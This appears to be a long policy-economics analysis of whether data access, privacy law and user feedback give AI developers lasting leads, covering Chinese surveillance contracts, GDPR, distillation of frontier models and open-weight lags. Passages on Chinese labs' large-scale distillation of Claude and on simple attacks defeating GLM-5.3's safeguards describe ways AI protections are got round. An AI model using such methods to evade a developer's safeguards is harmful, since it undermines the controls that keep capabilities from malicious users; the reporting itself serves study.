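A police contract could easily reduce a company's commercial output by taking engineers away from commercial work. But the company can use the same data for both police and commercial products. For example, an algorithm trained to follow a suspect from camera to camera can become the basis of one that follows shoppers around a store. The company might be able to reuse the algorithm even if the law forbade it to keep the footage. The rise in commercial products suggests that the benefit of this reuse outweighed the diversion of staff.

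Police work could also have taught companies how to manage large datasets, and those with data-rich contracts went on to write more software for storing and transmitting data. Beraja and colleagues therefore adjusted for how much of this software each company had written before its contract, as a sign of how much it stood to gain from such skills. The commercial effect barely changed, so they conclude that the data and the algorithms trained on them mattered directly. This inference is reasonable, but the test is indirect because they did not observe any company training a commercial product on police footage.

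The estimate was almost unchanged when Beraja and colleagues adjusted for the companies' age, funding and past output, and for the contract's value, the tasks it required and the wealth of the prefecture. This is evidence against a more obvious objection, that better companies won the better contracts. Companies with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, $35.3 million on average against $19.9 million for the others, but the output of the two groups had followed similar paths before the contracts. The effect also remained when the researchers left out Beijing and Shanghai, and when they left out contracts in a company's home province, where its political connections were probably strongest.

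This is good evidence that access to government data helps a company, but much weaker evidence that loose rules help a country. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* presented the research as a sign that states like China may have an "inherent and decisive advantage" in face recognition. But every company in the study was Chinese and worked under the same national rules, so the study can't show how they would have fared against foreign rivals. Beraja and colleagues raise a national advantage only as a question for further work. They also warn that giving data to selected companies could discourage new ones from entering, which would slow the industry.

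The study counts products but doesn't measure their accuracy, so a company that released two more mediocre products would look the same as one that released two more excellent ones. However, the effect did also appear in video recognition, the type of software that needs the most data. The study also compares contracts above and below a median without reporting how much more data those above it provided, so its results can't be used to calculate the gain from each doubling of data.

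### A loop between unrest and innovation

A second study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), describes something like a flywheel for the Chinese state itself. It combines records of protests and other unrest with records of police purchases of face recognition. Local police bought more face recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the three months after an episode of unrest. Other changes that tend to accompany unrest could explain these purchases, so the study also estimates the effect using unrest predicted by the weather, which affects whether people gather in the streets but has little to do with police budgets. The result was similar.

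Changes in the weather also made it possible to test whether the technology worked. Weather that would normally encourage unrest produced less of it where the police had already bought a lot of face recognition. Purchases of similar technology by other public bodies had no such effect, so general prosperity or enthusiasm for technology is unlikely to explain the difference. Police forces that had bought more face recognition also hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs.

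The companies also benefited. Within two years of its first police contract from a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more products, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for commercial customers. Companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers looked for harm to companies without contracts, which might have lost customers or engineers, but found that, if anything, those companies gained too.

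These figures are much larger than the gain of 1.9 products from richer data, but they measure the whole effect of a contract, including the money and the guaranteed customer. A state can provide both without surveillance data. The researchers point out that American military spending did the same for the early internet.

The loop also seems to limit itself. If unrest leads to purchases and those purchases reduce unrest, the government should have one weaker reason to buy more. The researchers expect demand to last anyway, because political control remains a priority for the government. They don't believe that China's stability rests mainly on AI or that its AI innovation comes mainly from repression.

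### How Chinese companies do in American tests

Developers from any country can submit face-recognition algorithms to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for testing. The 1:1 test has an algorithm decide whether two photographs show the same person, and the 1:N test has it search for one face among millions. If police data had given Chinese companies a lasting lead, that lead ought to show up in the results.

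For some years, looser rules seemed to help Chinese facial recognition companies. China's Yitu came first in NIST's 1:1 test in 2018 for the second year running, according to Biometric Update's *YITU takes top spot on NIST Facial Recognition Vendor Test leaderboard*. Another Chinese company, Deep Glint, topped the same test in August 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. China's SenseTime and CloudWalk led the 1:N rankings in spring 2022, ahead of the American company Paravision and the French company Idemia.

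That lead has since disappeared. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported in February 2023 that first places were divided among Idemia, CloudWalk, SenseTime and Japan's NEC. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in most scenarios of the 1:N test, including a search of 12 million mugshots. A month later, a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, rose sharply in the same rankings (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*). In the 1:1 test, CloudWalk was still among the most accurate in March 2026, along with developers from several other countries (Biometric Update).

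Chinese companies are therefore still competitive but no longer dominant. Idemia, which claims most of the first places, is based in the EU, under some of the world's strictest privacy rules. It has plenty of data because it sells to about 600 government agencies around the world. Its success suggests that a company can get enough images of faces without a permissive government at home.

Saturation is probably part of the explanation. Idemia's algorithm already found the right person 99.88% of the time in the mugshot search of February 2023, which leaves little room for a rival with more data to do noticeably better. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that the gaps between developers have narrowed further. There is still some room to improve, though. Idemia says it cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40% from its 2025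 entry.

NIST's tests have two weaknesses as a way to compare countries. Developers choose whether to enter, so a company that drops out of the rankings may have stopped submitting. NIST also mostly uses photographs such as mugshots and visa pictures, while Chinese police footage should help most with recognizing people in moving crowds seen from above.

Footage from one country may also be less useful elsewhere. In 2019 NIST found that many algorithms wrongly matched East Asian faces more often than white ones, but that several Chinese algorithms did not. Presumably they had trained on more East Asian faces. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences between demographic groups persisted in the 1:1 results of September 2026. A company that trains mostly on footage from Chinese streets would have to gather other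 data before it could serve Brazil or Nigeria equally well.

Some of these companies also lost foreign business because they worked with the police. In October 2019 the United States restricted American exports to SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and others over their alleged part in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. In December 2021 it barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, which had to postpone its stock-market listing. The companies survived, partly because their largest customer was their own government, so a permissive state can protect its developers from some of the consequences of loose rules, at least at home.

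### Pooling data from robots

China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 makes "embodied intelligence", AI that controls machines such as robots, a top national priority. According to Tong and Manea, the state coordinates purchases and sets up committees on technical standards, and large platforms combine the data from robots at many sites. American companies, by contrast, mostly buy robots separately and learn from them on competing platforms.

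If ten equally large companies pooled all their data, each would have ten times as much as it would alone. If each doubling of data cuts errors by 20%, pooling would cut their errors by about half. Competing companies may refuse such a deal, as Tong and Manea's model predicts when the extra output would lower prices too much. A government can order them to share, or buy enough robots that it can make sharing a condition of sale.

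By 2024 China was also installing more than half of the world's new industrial robots and had over two million in operation. These robots produce less useful data than their number suggests, because a typical one repeats a programmed movement thousands of times a day, and a general-purpose robot can learn very little from the repetitions. Data from different machines are also hard to combine when the machines have different arms, cameras and controls, which may be why China has put so much work into standards.

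Nobody has yet measured how much the Chinese data pools improve robots. If they do help, the advantage will come more from coordination than from loose rules. Recordings of a robot stacking boxes contain little personal data, so a state with strict rules could pool them just as well without relaxing any safety constraint. A single company with a big enough fleet could also get most of the benefit without state help.

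### What European privacy law cost in data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for every use of personal data, and it allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. The regulation took effect on a single day and in only part of the world, so economists have been able to measure its effects unusually well.

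The best estimate of how much data companies gave up comes from Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024). They used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European companies with similar American ones before and after the GDPR took effect. The European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computation than if they had kept pace with the Americans. Demirer and colleagues calculate that the law acted like a 20% increase in the cost of data.

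On a learning curve where each doubling of data cuts costs or errors by 20%, losing 26% of the data raises them by about 10%. If each doubling cuts them by 10%, the increase is just under 5%. These estimates are probably too high, because a company that has to delete data will start with what it needs least, and most of what companies keep in the cloud, such as invoices and customer lists, never trains an AI model.

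Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied the GDPR's effect on products by following 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the regulation drove out about a third of the available apps and halved launches of new ones. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users. The researchers worry more about the missing launches, because nobody can predict which new apps will become popular, so fewer launches also mean fewer successes. In their model, consumers eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

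This study's design is weaker than Demirer and colleagues' because the GDPR covered nearly every app in the store, leaving no good comparison group. The estimate relies on how abruptly exits rose and launches fell when the law took effect, so it would also include the effects of anything else that changed in the store at about that time.

The GDPR was meant to restrain data collection, but for a while at least it strengthened the companies that already had the most data. Garrett Johnson and colleagues (2023) examined the outside services, such as advertising and visitor statistics, that 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer of these services for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained ground on smaller rivals. The drop in use and the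 rise in concentration had both faded by the end of the year, except in advertising.

#### What the studies leave out

This research covers storage, apps and website services, and none of it measures AI capability. It mostly concerns the years before ChatGPT, when few of the companies involved were training anything like a modern language model. A country could therefore lose a third of its apps without its AI developers falling behind.

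Guy Aridor and colleagues (2023) came closest to measuring the quality of a model. They studied a company that uses machine learning to predict what visitors to travel websites will do. After the GDPR let people refuse tracking altogether, the company could no longer track 12.5% of its visitors. It could follow the rest for longer, however, because people who used to delete their cookies and then appear as new visitors were now refusing tracking from the start. The company's predictions did not clearly get worse, apparently because the lost data had included a lot of noise. Predicting travel bookings is a narrow task, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

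The GDPR puts European developers at one disadvantage that the studies don't capture. A company based in the EU must follow it for all its users, wherever they live, while an American company must follow it only for people in the EU. If both had the same customers worldwide, the American company could learn from most of them under looser rules. In the European market, the law limits both equally, so European developers get no better access to Europeans' data.

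One such limit delayed Meta by about eleven months. In June 2024 the company postponed its plan to train AI on the public posts of its European users, after Ireland's data protection regulator intervened. It began training in May 2025, with changes to its notices and a simpler way to object. Most of the old posts were still available by then, so Meta lost little of the data. A similar delay would do much more damage to a developer that needs fresh reactions to its current model.

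#### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen these rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Three of the changes would affect AI training:

- The GDPR would state explicitly that developers can rely on their "legitimate interests" to train and run AI models with personal data, without asking for consent. People would have an unconditional right to object.
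- Developers would get a limited exemption for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that remain in a training set despite efforts to keep them out.
- Data would no longer count as personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned, even if some other company could identify them.

The first change is modest, because Europe's data protection authorities already accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interests can justify AI training if the developer shows that it needs the data and that people's rights do not outweigh its interests. Meta relied on this basis for its European training. This change would mainly reduce the risk that a court or national regulator later disagrees, which matters most to small developers that can't afford a long legal dispute. The new definition of personal data could make far more material available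 for training, and privacy groups have attacked it for that reason.

The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to the Commission's proposed changes, and they had not done so by early 2026. A companion proposal on the EU's AI Act dealt largely with deadlines and paperwork, so it has less bearing on how much data a developer can use.

If the changes do pass, a strong flywheel should let European developers close part of the gap within a few years. If they remain as far behind, missing data probably wasn't what held them back.

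### Ukraine's wartime data

Ukraine has battlefield data that countries at peace can't collect. Its drones have recorded enormous amounts of video since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and its armed forces and government have gathered much of it in central systems for analysis and for training AI.

In January 2026, Ukraine's new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that allies would be able to train their AI models on Ukrainian combat data, Reuters reported. The government had also begun working with the American company Palantir on a secure environment where approved developers can train and test models. Such an arrangement lets Ukraine keep the data and decide who can train models on it.

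The evidence is thin, because nobody outside these programmes can see how much the data have improved any model. The policy is still informative about spillovers. Ukraine deliberately gives up part of its lead by trading its data, because it needs money, weapons and engineering from its allies more than it needs to be the only country with well-trained drones. It chooses which countries receive this spillover, whereas chipmaking knowledge leaked across borders whether governments liked it or not.

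Some of what Ukraine learns will reach Russia anyway, because Russia is fighting in the same war with its own cameras and can watch what Ukrainian drones do. The data also go out of date quickly, because both sides keep changing their equipment and tactics. Continued access to new recordings is therefore worth more than old recordings, which gives Ukraine some bargaining power for as long as the war lasts.

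However, Ukraine's position provides very little evidence about permissive rules, because the war produced the data and no other country could get them by abolishing its own safety constraints. Allied developers, most of them from countries with stricter rules and no war, may end up benefiting as much as Ukrainian ones.

### Chips, capital and researchers

These countries differ in more than their data rules, and the other differences are often far larger. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China had 15%. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, although the Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's spending. The 26% of stored data that European companies gave up looks small compared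 with these gaps.

Computing power is also easier to withhold than data. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers have had hundreds of millions of chatbot users to learn from in that time, but their best models have still trailed the American ones, though only by months. Domestic user data evidently did not make up for scarcer chips, though it may have kept the gap from growing.

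Researchers move between countries more readily than police footage does. The think tank MacroPolo found that 47% of the leading AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, but more of the leading researchers worked in the United States than in any other country. China's permissive data rules didn't keep researchers at home, probably because salaries, universities and access to the most computing power mattered more.

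Europe's weakness in AI also predates the GDPR, which may have made it worse but can't have caused it. By 2018 the largest internet companies were already American and Chinese, and Google had owned DeepMind, then Europe's most prominent AI laboratory, for four years. European start-ups have long complained of scarce venture capital and a market divided by language and national law.

Face recognition is where loose rules had the best chance of producing a lasting national lead. The models are small enough to need relatively few advanced chips, and the Chinese state was both the main customer and the holder of data that no company could buy. Chinese companies took first place in the American tests several times between 2017 and 2022, and the contract studies suggest that police data helped them get ahead. Developers in France, Japan and the United States then caught up without access to China's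 cameras.

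## How much of a developer's gain leaks to its rivals

The developers that caught up with China's face-recognition companies had to find their own images. A company that wants to catch up with ChatGPT or Claude can learn from the product itself, which is easier.

Anyone who can use a chatbot can distil it by training another model on its answers. They don't need to know how the developer trained the original, and they don't need any users of their own. If a developer spends a year learning from complaints that its answers are too long, a rival that trains on the improved answers learns the right length without receiving any complaints.

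Rivals can also see which features people like, read published research and hire each other's staff. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Sometimes a rival only needs to know that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons, but 130 days later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that reasoned in a similar way.

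### From copying style to copying skill

In March 2023, academic researchers trained a chatbot called Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. Training cost about $300. Vicuna's answers scored about 90% as high as ChatGPT's for quality when graded by OpenAI's GPT-4.

Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that such ratings were far too generous. They trained small models on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters thought about 70% of the copies' answers were at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and ability, the copies barely improved on the models they had started from, unless the training data closely covered the task being tested. The copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style. Adding more imitation data helped little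 compared with starting from a better model.

Copying works much better now. Copiers start with models that contain more knowledge, and reasoning models write out their steps, so a copier can train on the method as well as the answer. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 compared copying R1 with using reinforcement learning. DeepSeek took an open model about a twentieth of R1's size and trained one version with reinforcement learning and another on 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1.

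| Test | Small model, own reinforcement learning | Small model, distilled from R1 | R1 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 78% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 66% |
| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 43% |

The last column shows the difference between the two versions of the small model, which is how much distillation added beyond what the small model could learn by practising. This result is close to the best case for a copier, because DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning and could throw away bad examples. Companies that sell closed models often show only a summary of the reasoning.

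A copier may need very few examples. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a similar model on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on the same mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%. The competition has only 30 questions, so the model got 15 right instead of 8. Such a small dataset can't have taught the model much new mathematics, so it probably taught the model to use what it already knew.

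### The dispute over Chinese developers

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers of their paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, which could include text written by other AI systems. This kind of leak is very hard to stop, because any developer that trains on the web learns a little from the ChatGPT answers people have posted there.

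The most detailed accusation from a developer is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The company said that three Chinese developers had violated its terms by generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Their requests concentrated on coding, using software tools and multi-step reasoning, where Anthropic thinks Claude differs most from other models. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and such grades can serve as rewards in another model's reinforcement learning. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax had switched nearly half of its requests to it.

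These numbers are large enough to matter. MiniMax's total is about sixteen times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its small models. But the two counts aren't directly comparable, because one coding task can take dozens of exchanges and a copier may discard most of the exchanges it collects. Anthropic also doesn't estimate how much the copying improved anyone's model. It says Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but that explanation makes restrictions on chip sales to China, which Anthropic supports, look more effective.

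Other American developers have reported similar activity. OpenAI accused Chinese companies of this early in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Google reported in February finding a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

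China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, and four of the companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry also called the accusations groundless, but added that distillation is a common practice that American companies use too, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

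Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other records, and finds that Chinese organisations use American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. Copying therefore fairly clearly happens on a large scale, but how much it contributes to the finished models is much less certain.

### How far open models trail closed ones

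Many of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so outsiders can measure how far behind they are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as a given open-weight model on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

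The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By the same measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. These figures show no sign of closed developers pulling further ahead, although they gained hundreds of millions of users over the same period. If those users' data had given them a compounding advantage, the lag should have grown.

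The lag is often longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's average for general capability since January was four months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months for Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten for most of 2025. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged GLM-5.2 to be about four months behind in cybersecurity and six months behind overall.

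Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, or copying may transfer familiar skills better than unusual ones. Raschka's figure for the lag also leaves out unreleased closed models.

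#### What a few months are worth

The same lag can mean a small or a large difference in capability, depending on how fast the best models are improving. If the length of task that closed models can complete keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

closed models' task length / open models' task length = 2^(lag / doubling time)

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed models by 4.4 months, and that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long, so the lead in task length can grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

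A lead of a few months is also worth a lot of money. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, customers pay for the most intelligent model because it can do valuable new tasks, and the price of a task falls sharply once an open model can do it. As a rough indication of the price difference, AISI found that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on tasks that both solved every time. A leading developer can stay profitable, but only by continually moving on to new tasks before the old ones become cheap.

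### Copying or independent progress

A short lag doesn't prove that much has leaked. If an open developer is four months behind, copying may have saved it eight months or only one, depending on whether it would otherwise have been a year behind or five months behind. Irwin and Klenow could estimate a leak of about a third for memory chips because they knew how many chips each firm had made. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much each one learned from its own work and how much from its rivals' models.

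Some of the progress is clearly independent. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* attributes all the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, though that training could have included copied material. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes that model as the result of scaling up data, tools and other known ingredients.

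A model distilled from a rival's can surpass the original at something only if its developer adds something of its own. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models, which would follow if they did nothing else. But Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues that copies no longer always fall short of the original, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Axios reports that a later version, GLM-5.3, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on a test of finding known security flaws, though the comparison may be unfair to Fable 5, which passes some hacking requests to a weaker model.

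How quickly rivals catch up matters more for the data flywheel than why they do. If developers with far fewer users can match a leading model within months, the leader's user data did not stop them from catching up, whether they copied the results or found a substitute for the data.

### Withholding a model to prevent copying

A developer can limit copying by restricting who may use a model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The company wanted to keep a powerful hacking tool from criminals while trusted organisations repaired their software. The restriction also kept rivals from collecting the model's answers, so the episode is a rough test of whether withholding a model stops its abilities from spreading.

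The capabilities spread anyway, or rivals developed them independently. About five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models "have now arrived". That lag is within the usual range for models that anyone could buy. If copying a model's answers were the main way to catch up, rivals should have taken much longer to match a model they couldn't use.

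This is only one case, and it is hard to interpret because AISI found a similar jump in ability in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that same month, so a rival might have learned from that model instead. One developer's restraint protects its lead only if nobody else offers something comparable. By June, Uren (2026) was arguing in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was no longer possible to keep such capabilities from malicious users. The restriction was meant to give defenders time, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But it seems to have protected the developer's commercial lead for a few months at most.

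#### Why a partial restriction protects so little

A wider release brings in more data and gives more people the chance to copy, but these effects grow at different rates. User feedback grows roughly in proportion to the number of users, and some kinds, such as Meta's heart reactions, are very scarce. But a copier can learn something useful from a thousand good answers, which it could collect through a single customer.

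Suppose a developer cuts its users from 100 million to 10 million. If each doubling of data reduces errors by 10%, as in the rough estimate from Chatbot Arena, losing nine-tenths of its data would give it about 42% more of the errors that user data can fix. The cut would prevent almost no copying, because a rival needs only one of the remaining 10 million accounts. To stop a determined copier, the developer would have to exclude everyone it doesn't trust and would lose nearly all its data. So once strangers can use a model, fear of copying is a weak reason to keep the number of users small.

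Limits on a model's behaviour can work better. A developer can hide the model's full reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, or block requests that look like attempts at distillation, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. Ordinary users lose little and keep supplying feedback. Such a constraint could strengthen the developer's flywheel, because less of what the developer learned would leak to rivals.

At the other extreme, a developer can publish the weights. This is the most permissive kind of release and gives rivals the whole model. But it may bring in less data than an ordinary chatbot because, as AISI points out, customers can run an open-weight model privately and send nothing back to the developer. Moonshot and Z.ai can still learn from the services they run themselves, but they get no data from copies of their models that other people run.

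### Who gets the benefit of the leak

A leak doesn't necessarily help the constrained developer. American developers' terms generally forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competitor, so a company that respects those terms can't copy as freely as one that ignores them. A company that is careful about contracts isn't necessarily careful about safety, but one that is careful about both could be at a disadvantage on both counts.

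Open weights partly correct this. Once a developer publishes a model, cautious companies can build on it within the terms of its licence, as Cursor did with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Moonshot's models got some of their ability from Claude, as Anthropic alleges, some of what Anthropic learned may have come back to an American company this way. Beijing says American companies train on Chinese models too, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

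Safeguards spread less easily than abilities. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Axios reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, but anyone who has the weights can remove many of the protections. So a constrained developer may give up data to make its own model safer and then face a rival with similar abilities and weaker safeguards.

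### What rivals cannot copy

Distillation copies a model's behaviour at one moment, but it doesn't give the copier the records of what users asked, which answers they rejected or what they did next. Those records are most useful for finding what the model still does badly. A rival that trains on Claude's answers learns what Claude can already do, while Anthropic can also see where users gave up, at least among those who let it train on their chats.

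The difference matters most where feedback goes out of date quickly. A rival could imitate the edits that Cursor's Tab model suggests today, but it would need feedback from programmers who use its own product to improve the next version. Borrowing the market leader's suggestions also seems to have slowed the Chinese search company's own learning. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead of open ones partly through online reinforcement learning on users' feedback. This is a forecast, and the modest gains Cursor has published so far neither confirm nor refute it.

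A rival also can't copy the work customers have done to fit a product into their business. A company may have connected its assistant to its files and calendars, trained its staff to use it and let it build a memory of past projects. Another model that gives equally good answers would start without any of this. Hagiu and Wright's within-user learning is therefore much harder to copy than learning that improves the product for everyone.

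The measured lags can easily fail to reflect these advantages. The indexes consist largely of tasks whose answers a computer or an expert can check, and a model can do well on them without information about a customer's habits. Closed developers could be getting steadily better at understanding what their users want while open models stay three or four months behind on the benchmarks.

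## Frontier AI companies compared

In late 2026, the companies with the most users weren't pulling ahead, at least in capability. They should have been if a company's records of what its users want gave it an advantage that rivals can't copy. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and Google's Gemini app has more than 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). Anthropic has far fewer, yet in November its Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

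Early release seems to have given OpenAI a lasting lead in users. TIME reported in 2024 that Anthropic had trained a version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude followed in March 2023. Anthropic's consumer audience has remained far smaller than ChatGPT's.

### How permissive each company is

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent independent rating of these companies. Seven experts graded them on a scale from 0 to 4.3, using 37 indicators that range from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protections. The table compares the results with those in the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), and with two tests of how the companies' models behaved in May 2026.

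| Company | Safety score, December 2025 | Safety score, July 2026 | Prohibited requests refused | Hazardous virology questions (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | 86% | 42.3 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | 93% | 84.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | 77% | 99.5 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | no result | no result |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | 77% | 43.9 |

The index doesn't cover Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters and companions.

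The behaviour tests and the experts rank the companies differently. OpenAI's model refused more prohibited requests than Anthropic's. xAI, which got an F overall, did as well as Google on that test and almost as well as Anthropic on virology. Its low grade reflects other failings, such as no sign of a meaningful safety team. A company can therefore be permissive about some subjects and strict about others.

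Openness also raises a company's grade on the index. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered its survey, but xAI did not. The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The bigger problem for studying the flywheel is that the grades barely measure how much data a company gives up by being cautious. A good whistleblowing policy, for example, can raise a company's grade without reducing the data it collects.

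Developers lose more deployment data from limits on release, and Anthropic has gone furthest with these limits by withholding Mythos. Governments have also imposed some. Within days of Fable 5's public release in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it on national security grounds. According to the index, similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. The two companies with the strongest models therefore both lost some deployment because of legal constraints, regardless of their own policies.

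### Who trains on customers' conversations

The Future of Life Institute finds that all five rated companies now train on consumers' conversations by default. Character.AI's terms also let it train on chats.

Anthropic was an exception until 2025. It trained on chats only if users opted in, but from September 2025 it could train on them unless users opted out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice, without stating which setting was the default. Existing users had to choose by 8 October to keep using Claude.

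Business customers are usually exempt. Anthropic excludes its work, government and education products, as well as companies that use Claude through its API or Amazon's and Google's clouds. OpenAI and Google make similar exceptions for business accounts, but the index lists none for Meta or xAI. But Anthropic's consumer terms cover Claude Code, its programming tool, when people use it from personal accounts, so the company may learn a lot about programming from a fairly small number of users.

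Meta and xAI have another source of training data that their rivals lack. Meta trains on what people share on its apps, including posts, photos and captions, but leaves out private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI. xAI trains on posts on X. The strongest public models in late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, even though more than three billion people use Meta's apps. This suggests that human data in bulk is not the main thing a developer needs.

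### Anthropic's users and revenue

Anthropic does not publish its total number of users. Two outside sources, neither of them strong, measure different things. AI Directory gives 7.4 million monthly users of the Claude mobile app in December 2025 and 11.3 million users on one day in March 2026. SeoProfy estimates roughly 1 billion visits to Claude's website in one month, but one person can make many visits.

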